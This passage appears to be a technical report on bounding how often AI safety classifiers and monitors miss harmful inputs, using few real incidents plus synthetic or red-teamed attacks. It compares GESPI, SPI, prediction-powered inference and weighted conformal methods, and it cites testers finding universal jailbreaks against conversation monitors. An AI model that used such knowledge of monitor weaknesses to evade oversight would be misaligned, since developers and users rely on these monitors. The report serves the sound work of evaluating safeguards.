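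Synthetic inputs can contribute if each one is tied to a particular real input. In the design by Byun and colleagues, a researcher has a large collection of real texts, and people have labelled a small random sample of them. A language model uses each real text, labelled or not, as an example for writing a new text, which it then labels. The researcher can then compare the synthetic counterparts of the labelled texts with those of the whole collection.

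For a simple average, the idea leads to nearly the same formula as PPI++:

Ȳ + λ × (average over counterparts of all real texts − average over counterparts of the labelled texts).

The bracketed difference averages zero even if the synthetic texts are unrealistic, because the same generator produced both groups of counterparts from real texts in one population. If the labelled texts happen to be unusual, their counterparts will tend to be unusual in a related way, and the difference helps correct for this.

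Byun and colleagues implement the idea with the generalized method of moments, which economists use to combine several sources of information about a quantity. A moment condition is an expression whose average is zero when the unknown quantity has its true value. For the miss rate m, the expression could be H × (M − m). The estimator applies the condition for the target quantity only to the real labelled texts. It adds similar conditions for the synthetic texts, with a separate unknown that describes the synthetic population. One set of these conditions uses only the counterparts of labelled texts, and another uses all the counterparts.

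The calculation has two steps. In the first, the synthetic conditions do not affect the estimate of the target, because the target does not appear in them. In the second, the researcher measures how strongly the errors in the different conditions vary together and solves the problem again with weights based on those correlations, which lets the synthetic texts influence the estimate. The researcher does not have to set λ by hand.

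The experiments covered four questions from computational social science. The first two were how hedging and how first-person plural pronouns such as "we" affect the perceived politeness of requests posted on Stack Exchange and Wikipedia. The third was how certain wordings in headlines relate to their stance on global warming, and the fourth was how legislators' ideology relates to whether their bills concern the macroeconomy. Byun and colleagues analysed each question with both logistic and ordinary linear regression, for eight tasks in total, and averaged the results over 200 trials. GPT-4o supplied the predicted labels and the synthetic texts.

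The estimator with paired synthetic texts had the lowest mean squared error on all eight tasks, and it cut the error by more than half when few texts had human labels. Its confidence intervals contained the true value as often as they should, and they were narrower than those of the other methods on seven tasks. Much of the benefit came from the predicted labels on real texts, but adding the synthetic texts helped further on every task. Adding the same synthetic texts to a version of PPI++ gave no improvement on five of the eight tasks. The conclusions were the same with smaller open models.

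These results show that pairing can work with imperfect text generators. They are weaker evidence that it would work for a safety classifier, since the tasks involved estimating relationships in ordinary text, not the frequency of a rare failure. Byun and colleagues also warn that their guarantees hold only for large samples and may fail when labels are extremely scarce.

The pairing does not improve the estimate for a developer who has a handful of known attacks but no large real collection. Suppose a language model writes 100 variants of each of the 40 confirmed attacks. The 40 attacks are both the labelled texts and the whole collection, so the two averages in the formula are identical and their difference is zero. The estimate is 5%, as it was without the variants. Replacing the missing real collection with 4,000 unrelated synthetic attacks would not help either, because their average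 would differ from that of the variants for reasons that have nothing to do with the real population.

The developer also cannot treat the variants as 4,000 new observations. If the classifier missed all the variants of two attacks and caught all the others, the count would be 200 misses in 4,000, with a 95% upper bound of 5.6%. But the developer would have seen only 40 real attacks, which give an upper bound of 14.9%. The variants show how the classifier responds to rewordings of recorded attacks, but not how common those attacks are among all the attacks that real users send.

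### When the labelled sample contains no errors

Even when a design meets the same-population condition, the usual confidence interval can be badly wrong with few labels. The interval relies on the normal approximation, which treats the estimate as if it followed a bell curve whose width is estimated from the data. If a classifier misses none of 40 real positives, the estimated variance is zero, and the interval shrinks to the single point 0%. If the true miss rate is 5%, this happens in 13% of samples, so a "95%" upper bound fails at least 13% of the time.

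In PPI the problem is harder to see because the interval still has some width. Suppose experts check 40 inputs from real traffic and find none that is both harmful and unflagged. The grader agrees on all 40, and it predicts that 1% of another 4,000 inputs are harmful and unflagged. The estimated variance of the rectifier is then zero, so the interval's width comes only from the variance of the 4,000 predictions, and the normal approximation gives an upper bound of 1.3%. But the grader might be overlooking harmful unflagged inputs that make up 5% of traffic, in which case the true share could be 6%. A sample of 40 would contain none of these overlooked inputs 13% of the time.

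Einbinder and colleagues observed a milder version of this failure. In their image experiment, they allowed the error rate to exceed its limit in 10% of runs. With 130 labelled images and the version based on the normal approximation, the error rate exceeded the limit in 18% of runs.

A finite-sample interval avoids the problem because its guarantee holds at every sample size. Hoeffding's inequality (1963) gives such an interval for any quantity between 0 and 1, but it ignores how little the data vary. With no misses in 40 examples, its 95% upper bound is 19%. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2023) derives tighter intervals from an imaginary gambling game.

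To test whether the true average could be some value m, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against m as the observations arrive. After each observation X, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + b × (X − m).

The gambler chooses b before seeing X, and must keep it small enough that the money can never become negative. If the true average is m, the game is fair and the expected amount of money stays at one unit. The chance of ever reaching 20 units is then at most 1 in 20, so a gambler who reaches 20 has strong evidence that the true average is not m. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) defines the interval as the set of all m for which the money is still below 1/α at the end. Here α is the permitted chance of error.

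Suppose the classifier catches all 40 real positives, and a gambler bets as heavily as the rules allow that misses are rarer than m. Each catch multiplies the gambler's money by 1/(1 − m), for a total factor of (1 − m)^(−40). This reaches 20 when m is 7.2%, which is exactly the Clopper-Pearson bound. A single miss would leave this gambler with nothing, so a practical strategy bets less. At half the maximum stake, the bound for no misses rises to 13.5%, and the bound for 2 misses in 40 is 19.6%, compared with 14.9% from Clopper-Pearson.

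For counts of misses, then, the exact binomial bound is the better choice. The betting method is useful for PPI because the terms in a PPI estimate are not just ones and zeros. In the simulations in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, the betting intervals were narrower than the alternatives on skewed fractions with a small variance, because they adapt to both the skew and the variance.

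To apply the method to PPI, Einbinder and colleagues divide the unlabelled inputs into as many blocks as there are labelled inputs. With 40 labelled and 4,000 unlabelled inputs, each block has 100. For each labelled input, they take the average prediction in its block, add the true outcome and subtract the predicted one. The resulting 40 numbers are independent, and their expected value is the quantity of interest. They lie between −1 and 2, so the betting bound applies after a change of scale. The developer must fix the weight λ in advance, because tuning it on the same data would invalidate the finite-sample guarantee.

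For yes-or-no outcomes, Einbinder and colleagues offer an alternative that keeps the exact binomial bound. It counts the labelled inputs where the grader missed an error but ignores those where the grader reported an error that did not exist, which can only raise the estimate. The developer splits the permitted 5% chance of failure between two Clopper-Pearson bounds, one for the missed errors and one for the predictions on the large sample, and adds the bounds together.

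Applied to the 40 checked inputs and the 4,000 predictions, the methods give very different answers:

| Method | 95% upper bound on the share of inputs that are harmful and unflagged |
|---|---|
| PPI with the normal approximation | 1.3% |
| Expert labels alone, Clopper-Pearson | 7.2% |
| PPI with two Clopper-Pearson bounds | 8.9% |
| PPI with betting, heaviest permitted stake | 15.4% |

The Clopper-Pearson version of PPI splits the 5% error allowance into 0.5% for the large sample and 4.5% for the labelled one, and the betting figure assumes that the predicted errors are spread evenly over the blocks. Both bounds are looser than the one from the expert labels alone, even though the grader agreed with the experts all forty times. Forty agreements cannot rule out that the grader misses errors in several percent of inputs, and a valid bound has to allow for that.

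The comparison changes with more labels or more frequent errors. With a permitted error rate of 15%, Einbinder and colleagues found that the split Clopper-Pearson method gave a tighter bound than labelled data alone when labels were few. At a few thousand labelled examples, the betting version of PPI became tighter than the split Clopper-Pearson version. For a safety classifier, experts would have to read that many randomly selected inputs, most of which would turn out to be harmless.

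## Letting synthetic data adjust the threshold within limits set by real data

Guarded borrowing lets the synthetic positives shift the threshold, but only between two limits that depend on the real positives alone. It accepts some bias from the synthetic positives but restricts how far that bias can move the threshold.

The most general version is General Synthetic-Powered Inference (GESPI), which Bashari and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. GESPI treats an existing statistical method as a black box, runs it three times and combines the results. It works with conformal calibration, hypothesis tests and confidence intervals, among other methods.

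### Three thresholds and how they combine

Suppose the existing method is the conformal rule, which sets the threshold at the calibration score of rank α(n + 1), rounded down. The developer picks the target α and an extra allowance ε, then computes three thresholds:

- t_α, from the real positives with target α
- t_(α+ε), from the real positives with the looser target α + ε
- t_pool, from the real and synthetic positives together with target α.

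The final threshold is

t = max( t_α, min( t_pool, t_(α+ε) ) ).

This is the pooled threshold unless it falls outside the range between the two real-only thresholds, in which case GESPI uses the closer one. The upper limit, t_(α+ε), protects against synthetic positives that are too easy to catch, which make a high threshold look safe. The lower limit, t_α, protects against synthetic positives that are too hard to catch, which would push the threshold down and cause needless false alarms.

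With the 40 real and 4,000 synthetic positives, and α and ε both at 5%, the limits are the second-lowest and fourth-lowest real scores. The pooled threshold is the 202nd lowest of all 4,040 scores. However many synthetic positives the developer generates, they can only move the threshold within these limits.

In the running example, the classifier misses 5% of the real positives and 1% of the synthetic ones. Suppose it would miss only 3% of the synthetic positives with the threshold at the fourth-lowest real score. The pooled threshold, which lets through about 5% of the pool, is then higher than that score, so GESPI uses the fourth-lowest score instead. The guaranteed average miss rate there is 4/41, or 9.8%.

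With only 12 real positives, the limits are further apart in practice. At the 5% target, 5% of 13 is 0.65, which rounds down to zero, so the real-only rule flags everything and is unusable. At the 10% target, the figure is 1.3, which rounds down to one, so the threshold can be the lowest real score. Synthetic positives can therefore raise the threshold to a usable level while keeping the average miss rate to at most 1/13, or 7.7%.

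### What the theorem guarantees

Bashari and colleagues prove their main theorem for a simpler version that has only the upper limit, so that t = min( t_pool, t_(α+ε) ). For misses, it states that

average real miss rate ≤ α + min( ε, d ),

where d measures how differently the pooled threshold performs on real and synthetic inputs.

The ε part follows from the construction. The final threshold is never above t_(α+ε), so any input it misses would also have been missed at t_(α+ε), where the average miss rate is at most α + ε, the guardrail level. This argument doesn't depend on the synthetic scores, so the guardrail holds however bad they are.

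The d part comes from the pooled threshold. If every positive, including the new input, came from the synthetic population Q, this threshold would miss at most α of new inputs on average. But the new input and 40 of the calibration positives come from the real population P. The theorem defines d as the total variation distance between the outcomes in these two situations, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. An input is either missed or caught, so d is the difference between the two probabilities of a miss. With 4,000 synthetic positives and 40 real ones, d is roughly the gap between the real and synthetic miss rates at the pooled threshold. If that threshold misses 5% of synthetic inputs and 8% of real ones, d is about three percentage points and the average miss rate is at most about 8%. If it misses 20% of real ones, the guardrail applies and limits the average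 miss rate to 10%.

The theorem for the version with both limits is weaker because its bound includes another term, τ, the chance that the pooled threshold would fall outside the two limits even if all the data came from Q. For 40 real positives and these settings, τ is about 54%, so the theorem gives no guarantee better than 10%. The actual average miss rate is lower than that but still above the target, at about 6.1% if the synthetic positives match the real ones perfectly. In about 40% of calibration sets, the second-lowest real score is too high a threshold, with a true miss rate above 5%, and the lower limit prevents GESPI from choosing a lower one.

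With only the upper limit, the average in this ideal case would be about 4.8%, so a developer who worries more about misses than false alarms may prefer this simpler version. But without a lower limit, very hard synthetic positives could push the threshold far down.

### Why the developer has to give up some of the guarantee

Bashari and colleagues show that it is not a useful goal to use synthetic positives and still guarantee a miss rate of at most α whatever the synthetic data are. For any such method, there is one using only real data whose worst-case miss rate is also at most α and at least as close to α, up to an arbitrarily small margin.

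The reason is that the guarantee must hold for every generator, including one that always produces the same 4,000 texts. With those texts fixed, the threshold depends only on the real positives, so the method is a valid real-only rule. The same is true for every other set of synthetic texts, so the synthetic data can only select among rules that were already valid without them.

With 12 real positives, a developer could meet a 5% target for the average miss rate by flipping a weighted coin, using the lowest real score as the threshold with probability 65% and flagging everything otherwise. The average miss rate is then 65% of 1/13, or 5%. The developer might prefer to base this choice on the synthetic positives instead of the coin. But with some generators, that would mean using the lowest real score every time, and the average would rise to 7.7%. To rule this out, the developer would have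 to limit the influence of the synthetic data so much that using it would be no better than the coin in the worst case.

The result compares only worst cases, so synthetic data may still help when the two populations are similar, as Bashari and colleagues expect. They describe ε as what a user must accept in exchange for the chance to benefit.

### Choosing the allowance

Bashari and colleagues suggest treating ε as the extra error the developer could tolerate if the synthetic data turned out to be poor. Their rule of thumb is to set ε to a fraction of α, such as 0.2α or 0.5α. A larger fraction suits a developer who trusts the synthetic data more or is willing to take more risk.

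With few real positives, this rule of thumb can fail because ranks are whole numbers. For a 5% target, the limits are:

| Real positives | ε = 1% | ε = 2.5% | ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | flag everything | flag everything | flag everything to lowest score |
| 40 | 2nd-lowest only | 2nd- to 3rd-lowest | 2nd- to 4th-lowest |
| 99 | 5th- to 6th-lowest | 5th- to 7th-lowest | 5th- to 10th-lowest |

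With 12 real positives, neither suggested fraction has any effect. The smallest useful ε is 2.7 percentage points, which brings the guardrail level to 1/13. With 40 real positives, an ε of 1% also changes nothing, because both limits are the second-lowest score. A developer should therefore work out which ranks are available before choosing ε, then decide whether the guardrail level for the next rank is acceptable.

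The developer must also decide which kind of guarantee to relax. The 9.8% above is an average over calibration sets, but GESPI can also be applied to the risk-controlling rule, where ε is added to the permitted chance of failure. With 40 real positives, a 10% target and 95% confidence, the real-only threshold is the lowest real score. If the developer accepts 90% confidence in the worst case, the synthetic positives can raise the threshold as far as the second-lowest real score. With a 5% target they cannot help, because even a threshold at the lowest of the 40 real scores gives a true miss rate above 5% in about 13% of calibration sets. That exceeds the 10% chance of failure permitted at 90% confidence, so the rule still flags everything.

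### Testing a claim about a fixed threshold

A developer who has already fixed the threshold may want to show that the miss rate is below some limit. This is a one-sided hypothesis test, and GESPI combines three such tests in the same way as it combines thresholds. The developer can make the claim if the real positives alone support it at the usual 5% error level, or if the pooled data support it at 5% and the real positives support it at the looser level of 5% plus ε.

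Suppose the claim is that the miss rate is below 13%. If the rate were exactly 13%, the classifier would miss two or fewer of 40 real positives about 9% of the time, so the real positives support the claim at the 10% level but not at the 5% level. The pooled data, with 42 misses in 4,040, support it easily. With ε at 5%, the developer can make the claim, and the chance of making it wrongly is at most 10%.

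The same reasoning gives a confidence bound. Using the real positives alone, the miss rate is below 14.9% with 95% confidence and below 12.8% with 90% confidence. Pooling the real and synthetic positives gives a bound of 1.3%. With GESPI, the 4,000 synthetic positives lower the bound from 14.9% to 12.8%, and another 40,000 would not lower it further.

Unlike the threshold rule, the test does not need synthetic positives that closely resemble the real ones. Suppose the real miss rate is above 13%, so the claim is false. If the synthetic positives are harder to catch than the real ones, the classifier misses an even larger share of them, and the pooled test will rarely support the claim. The chance of making a false claim then stays close to 5%. Only synthetic positives that are too easy to catch can raise it toward 10%.

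Hard synthetic positives can still help when the claim is true. If the real miss rate is 3% and the synthetic one is 8%, both are below the 13% limit, and the pooled data will support the claim. Synthetic positives become useless only when they are so hard that their miss rate is near or above the limit. Developers therefore have a reason to ask red-teamers for attacks somewhat harder than those they expect from real users.

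Bashari and colleagues checked this behaviour in a simulation that tested whether a success rate was above 50%, using 50 real and 500 synthetic observations. The real rate was 60% and the synthetic rate was 55%, but GESPI still detected the difference from 50% more often than a test using only the real data. It detected the difference about as often as the real-only test did at the looser 7% level, which is the upper limit on GESPI's performance. When the real rate was 50% and the synthetic rate was higher, the rate of false claims rose above 5% but stayed within 7%.

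### Mapping real scores onto synthetic ones

GESPI grew out of Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference (SPI), an earlier method from much the same team. SPI applies only to conformal prediction and sets its threshold differently. Its central step, which Bashari and colleagues call a score transporter, maps the score of a new input to a score in the synthetic sample. The developer then applies to that score the threshold computed from the synthetic sample alone.

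If a developer has 40 real and 4,000 synthetic positives for a safety classifier, a new harmful input's score can take any of 41 ranks among the real scores. For each rank, the developer calculates a window of synthetic scores that would probably contain a real score of that rank if the two populations were the same. The parameter β controls the width of the windows. With β at 0.4, the value used in the experiments, a real score would fall inside its window at least 60% of the time. For example, the window for the third-lowest real score runs from about the 150th to the 410th lowest synthetic score.

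If the new input's score lies inside the window for its rank, the transporter moves it only to a neighbouring synthetic score. Otherwise, it moves the score to the nearer edge of the window. The classifier flags the input if the transported score is above the synthetic threshold, which for a 5% target is about the 200th lowest synthetic score.

For the lowest of the 41 ranks, the whole window is below the synthetic threshold, so the classifier always misses an input with that rank. For the fourth-lowest rank and above, the whole window is above the threshold, so the classifier always catches the input. The outcome depends on the synthetic data only for the second- and third-lowest ranks. Since a new real input is equally likely to have any rank, the average miss rate must lie between 1/41 (2.4%) and, in the worst case, 3/41 (7.3%).

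Bashari and colleagues show that the procedure reduces to a simple formula, which again keeps a synthetic threshold between two real scores, in this example the lowest and the third-lowest. Hard synthetic positives can therefore lower the threshold below the real-only one, which GESPI with both limits does not allow.

A second theorem for SPI covers the case in which the two populations are similar. It limits the gap between the average miss rate and the target to β, plus a term for the distance between the populations and a tiny correction for the size of the synthetic sample. With β at 0.4, this bound is very loose. Bashari and colleagues point out that an error as large as β would require every real score to fall outside its window, and they observe much smaller errors in practice. Reducing β tightens this bound but widens the windows, which weakens the worst-case bound. With β at 0.2,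 the threshold in the example could fall anywhere between a value that flags everything and the fourth-lowest real score. The developer can also choose the worst acceptable case first and then search for the smallest β that meets it.

The worst-case bound assumes that no two synthetic scores are equal. When a classifier gives many inputs the same score, Bashari and colleagues suggest adding a small amount of random noise to the scores. If a safety classifier scores almost every input at zero or one, the noise would satisfy this assumption but would also determine the order of most inputs.

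### Selecting synthetic examples that resemble real incidents

A developer might want to keep only the synthetic positives that look like the recorded attacks. With prediction-powered inference, reusing the labelled examples to make this selection would make the intervals too narrow. SPI and GESPI allow this reuse because their worst-case bounds depend only on the rank of a new real score among the other real scores. The developer can use all 40 real positives both to choose the synthetic ones and to compute the limits.

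Bashari and colleagues describe one way to do this. The developer divides the synthetic data into groups of equal size, which for a safety classifier could be attack types or prompt templates. The developer then compares each group's scores with the real ones using a standard statistic, the Cramér-von Mises distance, and keeps a fixed number of the closest groups. Another option is to rescale the synthetic scores to match the real scores more closely. SPI requires the developer to fix the number of selected examples in advance, but GESPI does not, because its guardrail holds for any procedure used in place of the pooled threshold.

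A test of this selection on photographs used 1,500 real images from 100 other categories as the synthetic data, and the method kept the 20 closest categories. When the target population was a single category, selection brought the error rate closer to the target rate. When the population was a mixture of 30 categories, the results varied more with selection than with all 1,500 images, because no small selection resembled the mixture.

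Selecting synthetic positives to match the real ones cannot add information about attacks beyond what the real sample contains. If the developer filtered the synthetic positives until their scores exactly matched those of the 40 real positives, the pooled threshold would be close to the real-only threshold, and the synthetic positives would contribute almost nothing.

SPI also has a label-conditional form, which gives a separate guarantee for each category. The developer divides the real and synthetic positives by type of harm and runs the method within each group. If a group has no synthetic positives, the developer uses the whole synthetic set for it. The classifier must produce a separate score for each category, since nobody knows the true category of a new input in advance.

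Letting synthetic data adjust the threshold can help when categories have few real positives. With only ten in each category, a 5% target for the miss rate forces the real-only rule to flag everything. If a worst-case miss rate of 1/11, or 9.1%, is acceptable, each category's synthetic positives could raise its threshold as far as the lowest of its ten real scores. A category with no real positives gains nothing, because it has no real score to limit the threshold.

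### Experiments with images and proteins

Neither paper tests its method on harmful inputs or a safety classifier. The closest experiment used credit-card transactions, but the error it controlled was flagging legitimate ones. The experiments still show how the methods behave when the synthetic data are good and when they are much worse than they look.

The main image experiment used 30 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The system listed possible labels for each image, and the target was for at least 95% of the lists in every category to include the correct label. Leaving out the correct label corresponds to missing a harmful input. Bashari and colleagues used 15 real images per category and 1,000 images from the image generator FLUX, set ε to 2%, and repeated the experiment 100 times.

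With 15 real images, the real-only method had to list all 30 labels. The synthetic images alone gave short lists, but their reliability depended on the category. The generated pictures of Siberian huskies looked realistic, yet a rule calibrated on them had coverage (the share of lists with the right label) of only about 60% on real huskies. GESPI kept average coverage above its guardrail level of 93%. The synthetic images were much better for magpies. The real-only rule at the looser 7% error level varied so much that its coverage fell to 60% in some runs, while GESPI's stayed close to 95% with much less variation.

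In the SPI paper, Bashari and colleagues used the same generator with a 95% target and found that synthetic-only coverage was 0.2% for admiral butterflies and 99.9% for barracouta, a kind of fish. SPI raised the butterfly figure to 93.6%, close to its guaranteed minimum of 93.7%, with an average of about six labels per list instead of 30. For magpies, SPI's coverage averaged 95.8%. The reported standard errors imply that the standard deviation of coverage across runs was about six percentage points for butterflies but only about two for magpies. With poor synthetic data, coverage was as variable as under a rule based on 15 real images, and good synthetic data made it more stable.

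The protein experiment is closer to setting a threshold on a safety classifier. AlphaFold2 predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and gives each building block (residue) a confidence score. The developer withholds predictions below a threshold and wants to limit the average share of residues whose predictions are accepted despite being wrong by more than 3 ångströms. Bashari and colleagues used 10 proteins with known structures and 1,000 synthetic ones, which were related proteins found in sequence databases. They set ε at 5% and averaged the results over ten trials.

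Across the trials, GESPI withheld fewer residues than the real-only method, and its error rate was close to the target. In one protein, with a 5% target, the real-only method withheld every residue. GESPI withheld 85.6%, and about 7% of the residues were wrong but accepted. This exceeds the target, but the guarantee applies to the average over proteins. In another protein, GESPI withheld about 48% of residues and the real-only method withheld 91%, and neither accepted any errors.

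These results depend on favourable choices. Nobody had measured the structures of the synthetic proteins, so Bashari and colleagues estimated their errors from AlphaFold2's predictions of its own accuracy. They also assumed that at most half of the residues in any protein would be badly wrong, which makes the real-only limits less strict. Finally, they drew the synthetic proteins from relatives of the ten real ones, so the two samples were already similar. Attacks that a developer generates from general descriptions have no comparable link to the real population.

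There is also little independent evidence so far. Simeone and Romano present SPI alongside prediction-powered inference in their review, but Romano co-wrote both the SPI and GESPI papers.

### Is the guarantee only a looser real-data guarantee?

A sceptic can object that GESPI's worst-case guarantee does not depend on the synthetic data, since it would still hold if the developer replaced the pooled threshold with a guess. A developer who accepts an average miss rate of 10% can already apply the conformal rule to the 40 real positives and set the threshold at the fourth-lowest score. This gives the same guarantee as GESPI with no more false alarms, and it doesn't require a generator.

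This objection is correct about the worst case, since Bashari and colleagues prove that GESPI's result never goes beyond the real-only result at the looser level. They reply that the real-only rule at the looser level always has an average error rate near α + ε, and that its error rate varies widely between calibration sets. With good synthetic data, GESPI's error rate is near α and varies less, which matters to a developer with only one calibration set.

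We can calculate the size of this benefit for the 40 real positives, with α and ε both at 5%. For the rows with matching data, we assume the pooled threshold's true miss rate is exactly 5%, which is nearly right for 4,000 synthetic positives.

| Method | Average true miss rate | Chance that it exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Real data only, 5% target | 4.9% | 8% |
| Real data only, 10% target | 9.8% | 42% |
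| GESPI with both limits, synthetic data match | 6.1% | 8% |
| GESPI with upper limit only, synthetic data match | 4.8% | almost zero |
| GESPI, synthetic data far too easy | 9.8% | 42% |

The reply is convincing when GESPI is compared with the real-only rule with a 10% target. When it is compared with the rule with a 5% target, the reply's strength depends on the version of GESPI. With both limits, GESPI is no less likely to produce a very high miss rate, because it never sets the threshold below the real-only one. It only raises thresholds that were lower than necessary, which reduces false alarms. With only the upper limit, GESPI almost eliminates very high miss rates while keeping the average miss rate about the same. The standard deviation of the true miss rate falls from 3.3 percentage points to less than one.

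This benefit disappears entirely if the synthetic positives are far too easy, so the developer has to judge whether they are. Bashari and colleagues suggest first testing whether the error rates on real and synthetic data differ significantly, and using the real-only method at α if they do. The guardrail still holds when the developer uses the same real data for this test.

With 40 real positives, however, the test will often fail to detect a large difference. If the synthetic miss rate is 1%, the developer can reject equality at the 5% level only if the classifier misses at least three real positives. When the true miss rate on real inputs is 5%, this happens in only about a third of samples. In the running example the classifier missed two, so the developer would go ahead with the synthetic positives.

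## Relying on synthetic examples under a stated assumption about the gap

GESPI lowered the upper bound in the running example only from 14.9% to 12.8%, because its guarantee has to hold for any generator. A developer who is willing to assume something about the generator can get a much lower bound. Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, start from the simplest case. If the real miss rate exceeds the synthetic one by at most Δ, then with 95% confidence

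real miss rate ≤ U_Q + Δ,

where U_Q is the 95% upper bound from the synthetic positives alone. In the running example U_Q is 1.3%, so a gap of at most one percentage point would give a bound of 2.3%.

The developer cannot determine Δ from the synthetic data. The developer might argue that Δ is zero because the test inputs are harder than real attacks, calculate it from a known difference in the mix of attacks, or infer it from gaps in other harm categories.

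### Assuming that red-teamed inputs are harder

If the classifier misses a larger share of red-teamed inputs than of real ones, the gap is negative and Δ can be set to zero. The synthetic bound of 1.3% then also holds for real attacks, and the developer needs no real positives.

This is most plausible when the testers have advantages that real attackers lack. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes outside testers who could read the conversation-monitoring model's reasoning and immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. With this access, the UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity (techniques that get many different prohibited requests past the safeguards) in every round of testing, often within hours.

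The recall figures that OpenAI publishes come from other kinds of test inputs, however. The table combines figures from that card with those in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card of July 2025:

| Classifier | Test inputs | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, topic classifier | Prompts and outputs representing ordinary traffic, with synthetic labels for "biology" or "not biology" | 96.0% |
| ChatGPT agent, reasoning monitor | Jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and borderline dual-use cases, with labels from biology experts | 83.8% |
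| GPT-5.6, whole monitoring system, biology | Borderline or plausibly high-risk cases derived from real traffic, conversations from OpenAI's investigations team, and synthetic examples | 94.8% |
| GPT-5.6, whole monitoring system, cybersecurity | The same three kinds | 80.6% |

OpenAI does not claim that any of these figures bounds the real miss rate. The 96.0% is the share of biology content, harmful or not, that the first classifier passes on for closer review, and OpenAI chose the threshold so that this share would be at least 95%. OpenAI describes the 83.8% as performance on challenging prompts. The ChatGPT agent card claims that users cannot cause severe harm through the routes OpenAI considered, but it bases this claim on several safeguards together and acknowledges that unknown universal jailbreaks may surface after release. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says only that the monitor performs comparably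 to the previous model's. It reports one recall figure per domain for the whole mixture of test inputs, so a reader cannot tell how often the system missed the cases from real traffic.

The monitor's 16% miss rate on hard cases may not be an upper bound for ordinary use. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical commentary on the card, argues that sophisticated users may well evade the monitor more often than the test inputs did.

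The cards' tests of the models themselves, without monitors, give some support to both views. ChatGPT agent gave unsafe answers to 12% of prompts from expert red-teamers but to only 3% of a filtered set of risky production prompts. But on cybersecurity, all six models that OpenAI compares in the GPT-5.6 card scored worse on production data than on synthetic data. So the case for a conservative test applies to prompts from skilled attackers, and a developer cannot assume it also applies to prompts written by a language model.

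Even a skilled red team's inputs may not stay hard to catch. OpenAI's automated search found a jailbreak that succeeded in 10% of attempts, and in none after OpenAI changed the safeguards. If a developer keeps such an attack in the test set after fixing it, the measured miss rate falls, while real attackers move on to other methods. The UK AI Security Institute expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

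Real attackers can also repeat whatever works. The miss rate on red-teamed inputs may therefore not be an upper bound on the real miss rate, even if those inputs are harder to catch than nearly every real attacker's. Suppose the classifier misses 10% of red-teamed inputs and only 2% of those from ordinary attackers. If one group finds a jailbreak that always works and uses it for a tenth of all harmful inputs, the real miss rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 100%, or 11.8%, which is higher than the red-team rate.

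In the running example, the real positives lean against the assumption, but 2 misses in 40 are too few to refute it.

### Assuming that only the mix differs

A generator might write realistic attacks of each type but in the wrong proportions. The developer can then correct the proportions. Let p_g be the share of real harmful inputs that belong to type g, q_g the share of synthetic ones, and m_g the miss rate within the type, which is assumed to be the same for both. Then

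real miss rate = Σ p_g × m_g,

and the developer can estimate it by giving each synthetic input of type g a weight of p_g/q_g.

Suppose the 4,000 synthetic positives include 3,600 direct requests, of which the classifier misses 18 (0.5%), and 400 requests disguised as fiction or code, of which it misses 22 (5.5%). The overall miss rate is 1%. Of the 40 real positives, 20 are direct and 20 are disguised. Each direct synthetic request therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each disguised one a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The corrected miss rate is

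0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 5.5% = 3.0%.

If the assumption is right, this estimate is much more precise than one from counting misses among the real positives. When the true miss rate is 3%, its standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, compared with 2.7 from 40 real positives alone. We need the real positives only to estimate how common each type is, because the miss rates come from the synthetic examples.

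The general form of this method, called importance weighting, replaces types with a density ratio, w(x) = p(x)/q(x), which measures how much more likely an input x is among real attacks than among synthetic ones. It relies on covariate shift, the condition that inputs with the same x have the same distribution of outcomes in both populations. A classifier meets this condition if x is the full text, because the same text always gets the same score, but the developer then needs the probability of every possible text, which nobody can estimate from 40 incidents. Grouping texts into types makes the ratio easy to estimate, but the assumption that each type has the same miss rate in both populations may then be false.

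#### Weighted conformal prediction

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, use the same weights to choose a threshold. The weighted rule replaces the counts in the ordinary conformal rule, including the extra 1 for the next input, with weights. In a version that gives every input the same threshold, the developer picks the highest t at which

[W(t) + w_max] / [W + w_max] ≤ α,

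where W is the total weight of the calibration positives, W(t) is the weight of those that score below t, and w_max is the largest possible weight. In the two-type example, W is 4,000, W(t) at the current threshold is 120 and w_max is 5, which gives 3.1%. The threshold therefore meets a 5% target. The average real miss rate stays at or below α if the weights are correct.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using prediction intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. When they changed the mix of test conditions, ordinary conformal intervals contained the true value only 82.2% of the time. Weighting with the true density ratio raised this to 90.8%. Coverage varied more from trial to trial than without a shift, because the weighted intervals depended heavily on a few observations with large weights.

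They measure this loss with an effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². For the two-type example it is 1,440, so the 4,000 synthetic positives carry about as much information as 1,440 with the right mix. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) shows that one very large weight need not reduce precision much. In its example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the calibration population and 1% of the target population, so its members have a weight of about 21. Under a bound based on the largest weight, 4,000 calibration inputs would count as about 190. But with a 5% error target, the spread depends on the average weight over the 5% of the target population with the highest weights. That average is 5.2, which gives an effective size of about 770.

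#### Weights from 40 incidents

These results assume that the weights are known. The developer can choose or count the synthetic proportions but has to estimate the real ones. Tibshirani and colleagues say that the density ratio can be estimated accurately with a large set of unlabelled inputs from the target population. For a safety classifier, that would mean a large collection of real attacks.

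If 20 of 40 incidents are disguised requests, the 95% confidence interval for their true share is 34% to 66%, which gives a corrected miss rate between 2.2% and 3.8%. Generating more synthetic positives would not narrow this range. Dividing attacks into finer types makes the problem worse, because a type that accounts for 5% of real attacks will be missing from 13% of samples of 40, and the developer would then give it a weight of zero.

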